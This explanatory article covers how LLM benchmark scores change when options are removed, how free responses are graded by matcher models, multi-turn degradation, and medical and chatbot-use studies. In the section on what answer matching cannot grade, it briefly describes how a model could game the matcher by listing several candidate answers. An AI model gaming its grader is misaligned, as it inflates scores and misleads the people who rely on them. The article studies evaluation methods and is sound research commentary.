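(These are the figures in the article's table. Its text assigns the drops of the third, fourth and fifth models differently.)

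Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that truly reasons should not lose accuracy on the modified one. They interpret the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns. But the modified version is harder even for someone who knows medicine, because they have to be sure enough to reject three plausible options instead of picking the best of four. The study did not test doctors on the same questions.

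Students also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In an experiment cited in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), their average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. That is a larger drop than DeepSeek-R1's or o3-mini's, though the exams were different.

Tam and colleagues also tested 28 models on MMLU. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer. The models' scores stayed close to normal when it replaced a wrong option, so its presence alone did not cause the drop. The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and then check whether it is listed, but it usually has to compare the options to answer an ethics question.

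Part of the problem is that models choose "none of the above" too rarely, which training can change. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions with this option. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed, so it apparently already had the knowledge to answer many of the questions. But when "none of the above" was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so the model had also begun to choose it too often. Averaged over both cases, accuracy rose by about 10 points, which closed more than half of the gap to ordinary questions.

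The medical study cannot separate a model's willingness to choose "none of the other answers" from its medical skill, because that option was correct in all 68 modified questions. A program that always chose it would have scored 100%. Including questions where that option was wrong would have solved this problem.

The drops are therefore poor evidence that the models had only memorized patterns, but they do show that many correct choices depended on having the right answer in the list. The two models built to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, so newer reasoning models may do better. However, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* found large differences between reasoning models. On bladder images where "none of the above" was correct, OpenAI's o3 chose it 45.5% of the time without worked examples,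 while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o chose it between 9.5% and 27.3% of the time, depending on the prompt.

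## What happens to scores when the options are removed?

The simplest way to stop a model from using the options is to remove them and have it write its own answer. Hendrycks and colleagues considered free responses too difficult to grade when they designed MMLU in 2020, but language models can now grade them well enough for researchers to ask the same questions in both formats. Scores fall sharply without the options, and only part of the drop comes from losing the chance to guess correctly.

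### Grading a free response

Answer matching has three steps:

1. The tester asks the model the question without the options, and the model answers in its own words.
2. The tester takes the text of the option that the answer key marks as correct and uses it as the reference answer.
3. A second model, the matcher, reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response means the same as the reference.

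The reference answer to the counting question from the first section is "76", so the response "seventy-six numbers" matches and "75" does not. In the version that Chandak and colleagues tested, a response must contain at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but "dog" does not match the reference "Labrador". Numbers must be within 1% of the reference.

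A model can also grade a response without a reference answer, a method researchers usually call LLM-as-a-judge. The judge has to work out whether the response is correct, and it may accept a mistake that it would have made too. In the nitrogen question from the previous section, a judge that left out the surroundings would accept 2.88 J/K as the total change in entropy. A matcher would only have to compare 2.88 with the reference answer, which is 0.

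### How well matchers agree with other graders

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, which measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the share of responses on which the graders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the two graders accept a share a of the responses on average, then Pₑ = a² + (1 − a)². Suppose a person accepts 50 of a model's 100 free responses, while a multiple-choice test marks the model correct on those 50 questions and 30 others. The two methods agree on 70 questions, so Pₒ is 0.70. But a is 0.65 and Pₑ is 0.545, so π is only 0.34.

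The first comparison used the hardest problems in MATH because a program can check their answers exactly and a multiple-choice version exists. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program when grading answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
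| Model calls each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text, with no options shown | 0.07 |

Given the reference answer, a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did better than a judge about 400 times its size. Multiple choice scored 0.26 because picking the right option was a poor guide to whether this model could produce the answer, not because anyone misread the letters. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the multiple-choice question right and the free response wrong.

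Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43. This method marked some wrong answers as correct and some correct answers as wrong, and these errors happened to cancel out in the average.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro and 792 to GPQA Diamond from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. Both graders considered 493 of the MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the GPQA Diamond questions suitable.

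On these questions, the larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges that weren't given the reference answers did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers. The human graders also compared responses with the reference answers, since nobody is an expert in all these subjects. So the result shows that a model can make this comparison as well as a person, but not that the reference answers are correct.

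Other studies have found that model graders usually agree with people, but not always. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a model grader and two annotators agreed almost perfectly on 400 short answers. In *QuArch* (2025), a model agreed with the experts' consensus on computer architecture questions 89.4% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 90.9% of the time.

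A grader that is consistently too strict makes the drop in scores from multiple choice look larger than it is. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that the grader for its legal questions often rejected answers that were correct but not specific enough. It accepted 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers, while human raters accepted 72.0%.

### How far scores fall

Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by over 20 points across the models they tested when the options were removed, and the best model scored 60%. They used only the 126 questions suitable for answering without options, so vague questions are unlikely to explain much of the drop. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher both with and without options.

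A study of news questions largely rules out another explanation, that the models had memorized the answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on questions about the day's BBC reporting in six languages. For one day, April 6, 2026, they asked the questions both with five options and without any. Three language models graded the free responses against reference answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of the responses.

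Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on the grader. The gap was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for the older GPT-4o mini. (Gemini 3 Pro's result is less certain because it covers only 100 of the 150 questions, and the model was also one of the graders.)

Options can help a model choose the right answer even when its own answer is imprecise. One question from the main part of the study asks for the rate of gun licenses in British Columbia. GPT-5 calculated about 6.05 per 100 people from figures it found online, then correctly chose "About 6,240 gun licenses per 100,000 people" because it was close. Options can also mislead a model. Another question asks what a Canadian television show cost per episode, which the source article gives as C$5 million, or 3.6 million US dollars. Claude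 4.5 Sonnet found both figures but chose "C$3.6m", which has the wrong currency.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) also reports that options can turn a wrong calculation into a correct answer. Models often calculated a wrong value and picked the nearest option, sometimes after remarking that their result was not on the list. The study found errors in the answer keys of 19 of its 67 problem templates. Removing these raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points without options but only 2 to 6 points with them. Errors in the key therefore lower accuracy more without options, because a model given options can still pick the wrong value that the key marks as correct.

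The largest drops occur on medical questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 questions from MedQA and two other medical tests, with and without the options. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the free responses against the reference answers, and a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. On MedQA alone, the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 94.7% to 76.5%.

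The last two columns of the table divide the total number of tokens, including the prompt, by the number of questions.

| Model | With options | Without | Drop in points | Tokens per question with options | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 1,620 | 490 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 2,620 | 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 1,890 | 990 |
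| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 1,950 | 1,270 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 1,620 | 180 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 1,680 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 1,820 | 570 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 5,730 | 530 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 1,810 | 210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 1,890 | 900 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 1,870 | 420 |
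| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 1,690 | 390 |

Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data, such as Google's two MedGemma models, rely more on the options. Some of the drop in scores may instead come from the models reasoning less. Without options, the MedGemma models used only about 200 tokens per question, including the question itself, so they can hardly have reasoned before answering. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the next largest drop, used less than a tenth of the tokens it used with options. The token counts are not fully comparable, because the prompts differed and the figures with options include a fourth test with long texts.

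### How much of the drop is lost guessing?

Blind guessing explains little of the gap. Correcting for it as in the first section lowers the news score from 86.9% to about 84% and the medical score from 82.3% to about 76%. Both are still far above the scores without options.

Part of the remaining gap arises because some questions are incomplete without their options. One question in the medical study reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which nobody could answer without seeing the statements. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not remove such questions, so the 31-point drop they measured overstates how much the models depended on clues in the options.

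Other questions make sense on their own but leave unclear how much detail the answer needs. The correct option for the MMLU-Pro question about bacteria lists six cell components that bacteria lack. A biologist who answered "a nuclear membrane, mitochondria and a Golgi apparatus" would be right, but a strict matcher would reject the answer because it leaves out the other three.

Chandak and colleagues changed the balance of subjects in the tests when they filtered out unsuitable questions. They first used a language model to cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and human graders then rejected more than a third of a sample of 800. GPQA Diamond lost 72 of its 198 questions. Science and mathematics questions survived more often because they tend to have one definite answer. The number of questions on law, psychology and history fell significantly, so a model's score on the remaining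 questions is a weaker measure of its ability in those subjects.

Eltahir and colleagues use answer pooling to make elimination harder while keeping the options. They group several questions on the same text or topic and combine the questions' options into one list. With five four-option questions, the model has to match each question to one of 20 options. The list includes the correct answers to the other questions, so ruling out three implausible options is no longer enough. Grading remains exact, and the correct answers still help clarify the questions.

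Pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 7.5 points on GPQA and by only about 1 point on MMLU-Pro. Weaker models lost more, with Qwen2.5-7B falling from 42.6% to 25.0% on MMLU-Pro. The longer list alone does not seem to explain the losses, because when the researchers filled the pool with unrelated answers on a reading test, every model did at least as well as on the ordinary version. All the models answered without extended reasoning, so the losses might differ in normal use.

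These results suggest that the strongest models gain little from eliminating wrong options on some tests. If such a model still loses many points when the options are removed, the main reason may be that it can recognize an answer it would not have produced, or that the question is unclear without them.

### Why rankings changed in one study and not in another

Chandak and colleagues found that removing the options changed the ranking of 17 models. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. In the news study, by contrast, the ranking of the six chatbots was the same regardless of which model graded them.

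The two results are compatible. Suppose model A leads model B by L points with options, and removing the options costs them d(A) and d(B) points. They trade places only if

d(A) − d(B) > L.

Few chatbots in the news study had similar scores. In its main two-week test, the six chatbots ranged from 69.0% to 95.6%, and the weaker ones tended to lose more without options, which usually widened the gaps. Six models also form only 15 pairs whose order could change, compared with 136 pairs for 17 models. Chance accounts for some of the changes among the 17 models, because a score on 126 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, but several of the changes were statistically significant.

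The kind of model may also affect the scores. The news study tested only commercial chatbots. Chandak and colleagues also tested open models whose developers had more reason to care about multiple-choice scores, and they suggest that commercial models did better without options because companies optimize them for conversation.

Training on multiple-choice questions can widen the gap between a model's accuracy with and without options. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B on multiple-choice questions alone, its accuracy with options rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, while its accuracy on open-ended versions stayed at 26.6%. A developer who trained a model this way could overtake a rival on a multiple-choice test without improving the model's answers to open-ended questions.

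The medical study shows both patterns. The top four models kept their order, but MedGemma 27B fell from fifth to eighth and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh. The rank correlation between the two formats is 0.91. Removing the options also separated models with nearly equal scores. GPT-5.6 Luna led Qwen 3.7 Plus by 0.2 points with options and by 5.2 without them.

### What answer matching cannot grade

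Many useful tasks have no single reference answer. Two good translations of a letter may share few words, and there are many ways to write a working program or a correct proof. For these tasks, Chandak and colleagues recommend methods other than matching, such as running the program or grading the response against a list of criteria. Even short responses can be hard to match if many answers are correct. If the task is to name an odd number, checking whether the response is odd is much easier than comparing it with a reference.

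A model could also learn to exploit the matcher. Chandak and colleagues told the matcher that a response may include additional possible answers and that it need not judge whether the response is correct. A model that is unsure between 75 and 76 might therefore get credit for offering both. The researchers did not test for this. They suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside the matcher-based ones, because a model that does well only with a matcher would look suspicious.

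Removing the options does not eliminate contamination, because a model that has memorized an answer can still write it down. However, experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that weak memorization helps less when the model must produce a long solution.

### Cost and adoption

Multiple-choice tests are cheap to grade, but models often write more when they are given options. Chandak and colleagues found that models tended to solve the problem first, then try again or go through the options one by one if their result was not listed. Free responses were shorter for all 17 models, which offset the cost of matching them to the reference answers. The total cost was no higher than for multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and could be lower with the cheaper Llama 4 Scout.

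A more expensive grader can make free-response testing cost more than multiple choice. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $18.85 for free responses from 12 models and about $105 for Claude Sonnet 5 to grade them along with an equal number of outputs from another experiment. If half of the $105 went to the free responses, the free-response test cost about 40% more per question than multiple choice, though the total was only about $70 for more than 30,000 graded answers.

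Some newer benchmarks were built for free responses from the start. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, both use a model to check responses against the reference answers. Question writers for BrowseComp and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, were asked for questions with one short, indisputable answer that would not change over time. This avoids most of the vagueness that makes old multiple-choice questions hard to convert to free response, but it excludes questions without such an answer.

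*ListQA* (2026) extends the approach to questions whose answer is a list. A model grades each item in the response separately, so a partly correct list earns partial credit. The model's grades matched human grades on 92.8% of 3,313 items. *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and grades each response against several criteria. Its grader's judgments matched those of two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of the criteria, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. When the grader was wrong, it usually gave too much credit.

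## How do exam questions differ from what people ask chatbots?

An examiner makes sure that an exam question is complete, accurate and answerable, even without its options. Much of what people send to chatbots is not a question, and the questions they do ask may lack details, contain mistakes or have no answer, because no examiner has checked them.

### What people use chatbots for

The best public record of ordinary use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study written mostly by OpenAI employees. It randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, so nobody on the team had to read them. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, meaning advice fitted to the person, such as a workout plan or help with homework. Requests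 for help with writing and requests for information made up 24% each. Programming accounted for only about 4% over the whole period.

The sample leaves out company and university accounts, users under 18, people who weren't logged in, deleted conversations, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. It also misses programmers who use OpenAI's models through other software.

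OpenAI's newer *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, but OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use because it omits company accounts and the coding tool Codex. Guidance, writing and information were still the three largest uses in the second quarter of 2026, while images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages (OpenAI, *From asking to doing*, 2026). More than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026), whereas MMLU and GPQA are in English.

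People who use Anthropic's Claude do more coding. For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and classified what Claude produced in them. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. That figure understates coding with Claude because it excludes Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. The Decoder reports a coding share of 35% from Anthropic's February data, but that figure comes from a different classification, so the two figures don't show a decline. Claude's users are also unusual, in that about 30% of its use relates to computing jobs, which make up 4% of US employment.

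WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers record them. Its users chose an unusual website, and a few heavy users may dominate parts of the collection. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified the 37,845 Australian conversations in WildChat's largest release. Chitchat, role play and personal reflection made up 60% of the Australian conversations in June 2025, compared with 7.5% in the OpenAI figures that Ma and colleagues quote for users worldwide.

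| Record | Guidance | Writing | Information | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, mid-2025 | 29% | 24% | 24% | 4% |
| WildChat, Australian part, 2023 to 2025 | 15% | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| Claude chats, spring 2026 | 11% | about a third | 17% (explanations) | about a sixth |

The categories in the last row only roughly match those in the other rows, because Anthropic sorted conversations by what Claude produced rather than by what the user wanted.

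Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, avoided some of these problems by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Depending on the country, 55 to 64% of conversations were about personal matters, and coursework was about as common as work. They also found uses that OpenAI's categories hide, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. The participants do paid online tasks, and two thirds are men, so they don't represent their countries either.

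Only some of this use resembles an exam. In the ChatGPT study, the closest categories are seeking information (24%), tutoring (10%) and mathematical calculation (3%). Together they make up about 37% of messages, but this overstates the resemblance because seeking information includes recipes and shopping. Writing is the least like an exam. About two thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarize text that the user supplies, and no question in MMLU or GPQA tests that.

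### One complaint, asked two ways

Even a medical question, the kind of request that MedQA seems to cover, looks different when it comes from a user. This invented question follows the style of a licensing exam:

> A 34-year-old man has had severe pain in his right side for three hours. It comes in waves and spreads to the groin. He has vomited twice. His temperature is 36.9 °C. A urine test shows red blood cells but no white blood cells or bacteria. What is the most likely diagnosis?
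> (A) Appendicitis  (B) Kidney stone  (C) Kidney infection  (D) Gallstones

The answer is B. The same man might write this to a chatbot:

> been getting a really bad pain in my side since lunch, comes and goes. had a takeaway curry last night so must be food poisoning. still got some amoxicillin from when I had my tooth out, how many should I take? flying to spain tomorrow

| | Exam question | Message |
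|---|---|---|
| Facts that matter | all given, including test results | no age, temperature or urine test, and no mention of where the pain spreads |
| Facts that don't | few | the tooth, and probably the curry |
| Premises | true | he assumes that he has food poisoning and that an antibiotic will help |
| Options | four | none |
| Acceptable answers | one | several, such as asking about fever first or explaining when to see a doctor |
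| Follow-up | none | he may mention in his next message that there is blood in his urine |
| Not knowing | never the right answer | nobody can diagnose him from this, so a good reply asks for more or admits the uncertainty |

The message is easier than the exam question in one way, because a useful reply doesn't have to diagnose a kidney stone. It has to tell him not to take the leftover antibiotic, and that severe pain of this kind needs medical attention before he flies. A model could give that advice even if it got the exam question wrong, or it could get the question right and then tell him how many tablets to take because he asked.

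Exam questions differ from real messages in all of these ways at once, so comparing scores on the two would not show which differences matter. The experiments that removed the answer options isolated one difference. Other experiments have isolated how the model receives the facts.

### When the facts come one at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one GSM8K problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be until he is ready for his snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. A model that uses the rate and target to answer before it receives the melting detail will get three hours.

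GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It selected at most one piece to reveal in each message, based on the whole conversation so far. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including school math, Python functions, database queries and commands to other software, and ran ten conversations per instruction.

When an instruction was split across several messages, models scored on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. This is a relative drop, so a model that scored 90% would fall to about 55%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.2% to 64.3% in math and from 97.8% to 36.3% on commands to other software. Scores dropped even though the split version gave models several chances on tasks with a right or wrong answer. The program checked every answer they offered and ended the conversation at the first correct one.

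To check whether the splitting had lost or garbled information, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message. Scores stayed at 95% of the original level, so the models could use the pieces, but not when they came one by one.

The models could often solve the split problems, but not reliably. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Splitting the instruction lowered scores on the good runs by only 16%, but it more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, to about 50 points. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, guess at missing details, and then build on their own wrong answer when the real details arrived. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored with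 the original instructions.

This loss could be larger or smaller in real use. Laban and colleagues think it is probably larger, because the simulated user always supplies every fact in the end, which real users may not do, and never changes its mind. But a person who knows about the melting snowballs might object to "three hours" at once, which the simulated user did not do. Many requests are also complete in the first message. In the Australian WildChat data, conversations about health or with a tutoring purpose averaged 3.1 turns, and translations only 1.35. But Anthropic found that the median Claude chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds.

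### Repeats on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran their own version on the four tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. They revealed the pieces in a natural order so that a confusing sequence could not have caused the drop.

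| Task | GPT-5.2, all at once | GPT-5.2, in pieces | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, all at once | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 83.2% | 39.4% | 98.3% | 78.4% |
| Database queries | 96.3% | 49.4% | 94.4% | 43.6% |
| Commands to other software | 90.2% | 35.6% | 92.2% | 42.3% |
| School math | 94.5% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 78.8% |
| Average | 91.1% | 48.5% | 94.7% | 60.8% |

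(The paper gives GPT-5.2's first average as 92.7%, which doesn't match its four task scores.)

The GPT-5.2 results may understate the model's ability. It scored 83.2% on the complete Python tasks, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 96.6% in the original study, so GPT-5.2 may have been running with little or no reasoning. DeepSeek's model used reasoning and still lost about a third of its score. Both repeats date from February 2026, before the release of GPT-6.

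Liu and colleagues argue that the loss comes from how models interpret users, not from a lack of ability. When a request is vague, a model assumes the user means what a typical user would, and it may take the user's silence about a wrong answer as approval. To test this, they had a second model rewrite the conversation as one clear request before the first model answered. GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, which recovers more than half of the loss.

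They also claim that better training alone cannot close the gap, because the missing information is not in the conversation. That is true of the early messages, but by the end the user has stated every fact. A later experiment also counts against the claim. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait or ask for missing details. They then trained each model to answer a problem split across several messages as it would answer the same problem in a single message. On school math, the models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message scores, and a little further training recovered most of the loss on database queries and commands.

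Part of this gain may be specific to the test. Chen and colleagues made their practice conversations by splitting other GSM8K problems with the same procedure, so the model was trained on the test task. A model also loses little by waiting in the simulation, because more facts are always coming. A model talking to the man with the pain in his side cannot tell whether he has finished describing his problem, and he would soon get annoyed if it kept putting off its answer.

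### Exam cases as patient interviews

A MedQA question opens with information about the patient, most of which a doctor would have to find out. In 2025, Johri and colleagues published CRAFT-MD, a test of how well models gather this information, in *Nature Medicine*. They turned written exam cases into conversations in which one AI system plays the patient and the model under test plays the doctor. According to *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, the test covers whether a model can lead the conversation, take a complete history and reach the right diagnosis.

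*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the method with questions from neurosurgery board exams. Diagnostic accuracy again fell when the models had to gather the facts in conversation. The team adapted the method to patients who are not fully conscious and let the model request examination and test results.

The drop has a different cause from the one in the snowball problem, where the simulated user eventually volunteers everything. In an interview, a fact the doctor never asks about may never come up, so a model with perfect medical knowledge can still fail. Simulated patients are probably easier to interview than real ones, since they work from a written case and have no reason to forget, exaggerate or hide anything.

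### Grading the reply instead of the diagnosis

HealthBench, which has replaced MedQA in OpenAI's reports, is closer to the message about the curry. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped build it. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. There is no single right answer, so a grading model checks which criteria the reply meets from a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation.

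For the man with the pain, a rubric might give points for asking about fever, correcting the idea that leftover antibiotics will help, and saying when to seek urgent care, and deduct points for suggesting a dose. The score is the share of available points a reply earns. A score of 63% on HealthBench doesn't mean that 37% of the replies were wrong, because a safe reply can miss several criteria. A reply that meets most of the criteria can also still contain a dangerous sentence.

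This format covers things a multiple-choice exam doesn't test, including missing facts, false premises and the need to ask for more information. Early results suggest that models were weakest in these areas. Average scores doubled within a year, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* describes models as unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context, and reports worst-case performance about a third lower. These weaknesses matter more than the average score to someone with an urgent problem.

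HealthBench still grades only one reply per conversation, so a model can earn points for asking a good question without having to use the answer sensibly. Long rubrics may also favor long replies that mention everything over short ones that a worried person would read to the end. The grader is itself a language model, with the weaknesses described in the previous section.

### Microsoft's diagnosis test

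*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary of the case and can ask questions or order tests until ready to make a final diagnosis from the findings. A separate model, called the gatekeeper, has the full record and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. The benchmark measures accuracy and adds up what the visits and tests would have cost, so ordering every test counts against the doctor or system.

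MAI-DxO, which Microsoft built for this test, directs a language model to act as a panel of physicians who propose possible diagnoses and choose the next question or test. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. Microsoft chose cases that are hard to diagnose, so the comparison is weak evidence about everyday medicine.

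MAI-DxO's accuracy suggests that an AI system can do well even when it has to ask for the facts. The models in the snowball experiment got no hint that anything was missing and answered as they would by default. But MAI-DxO follows a procedure designed to gather information before answering, so its score measures the whole system and doesn't show what the underlying model would do in an ordinary chat.

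The gatekeeper also gives much better information than a patient would. It answers from a complete record in precise medical language and can supply the result of any test in the file, whereas the man with the pain in his side can't order a scan from home. The cases all have a serious and definite diagnosis, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would alarm someone with a minor illness. The journal also publishes its cases with the diagnoses, so some of them may have been in the underlying model's training data.

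## Do exam scores predict how well people do with a model's help?

A benchmark score measures how well a model answers a complete question. Two studies compared such scores with the results of people who consulted the same model. On MMLU questions, people did better with a model than alone, but usually worse than a strong model by itself. On medical scenarios, people who used a chatbot did no better than people who mostly used search engines.

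### MMLU questions in a chat window

For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions from five MMLU subjects and had online workers in the United States answer them. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. About half had to try each of the nine alone before opening the chat, and the rest could go straight to the chatbot. Participants were paid $5 plus ten cents per correct answer. The main study had 650 participants and, together with two pilots, produced 7,336 conversations.

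The researchers also scored each model alone in two ways, with 50 attempts per question. In the letter-only version, which many leaderboards use, the model had to reply with a single letter, so it could not reason first. In the free-text version, it received the question and options with no instructions and could respond in any form, and GPT-4o extracted the answer. The last column of the table is for people who went straight to the chatbot.

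| Model and subject | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary math | 74% | 99% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, high school math | 49% | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, college math | 44% | 73% | 28% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96% | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 80% | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| Llama, elementary math | 43% | 88% | 81% | 86% |
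| Llama, high school math | 30% | 64% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama, college math | 30% | 41% | 40% | 46% |
| Llama, physics | 57% | 62% | 46% | 67% |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 31% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

The letter-only score differed from the users' score by 21 points on average and was usually lower. A person in a chat benefits from the model's reasoning, which the letter-only test doesn't allow. The free-text score differed from the users' score by 10 points on average. For GPT-4o, it was higher than the users' score in every subject except moral scenarios.

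GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points in free text, but only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question first. GPT-4o's users still did at least as well as Llama's in every subject, so the benchmark ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference. Ranking them was easy, though, because there were only two models and they differed greatly in strength.

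A model's accuracy on a given question was a poor guide to how well its users did on that question. The correlation between free-text accuracy and user accuracy was only about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Few people answered each question, so chance would have lowered the correlation even if the two scores measured the same thing. But when Chang and colleagues simulated users who had the same chance of success on each question as the model alone, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.94, so chance explains little of the shortfall. Combining the model's accuracy with that of people working alone raised the correlation with user accuracy to between 0.55 and 0.63.

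### How people and models changed each other's answers

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern implicit in a benchmark, in which the user asks nearly the original question, gets an answer and submits it.

They then looked at questions that the model had answered correctly on its own in all 50 attempts but that a user got wrong. There were over 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. The model gave the correct answer in 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. So the user sometimes ignored a correct answer, but more often the model never gave one. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real message was not a close rewording of the question. Users often asked something related but different, or left out a fact that a math problem needed.

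One of the test questions asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. A user might ask only how this kind of rounding works. The model could explain it correctly without mentioning 559, and the user would still have to apply the rule to the four numbers. On the benchmark, the model is scored on solving the whole problem itself.

The researchers disabled copying and pasting, which may have made this more common. They reasoned that people with their own questions have no text to paste. That fits the man with the pain in his side, but not a student with a worksheet on the screen. The free-text score probably predicts well how the student will do with the model's help, since that test amounts to pasting in the question.

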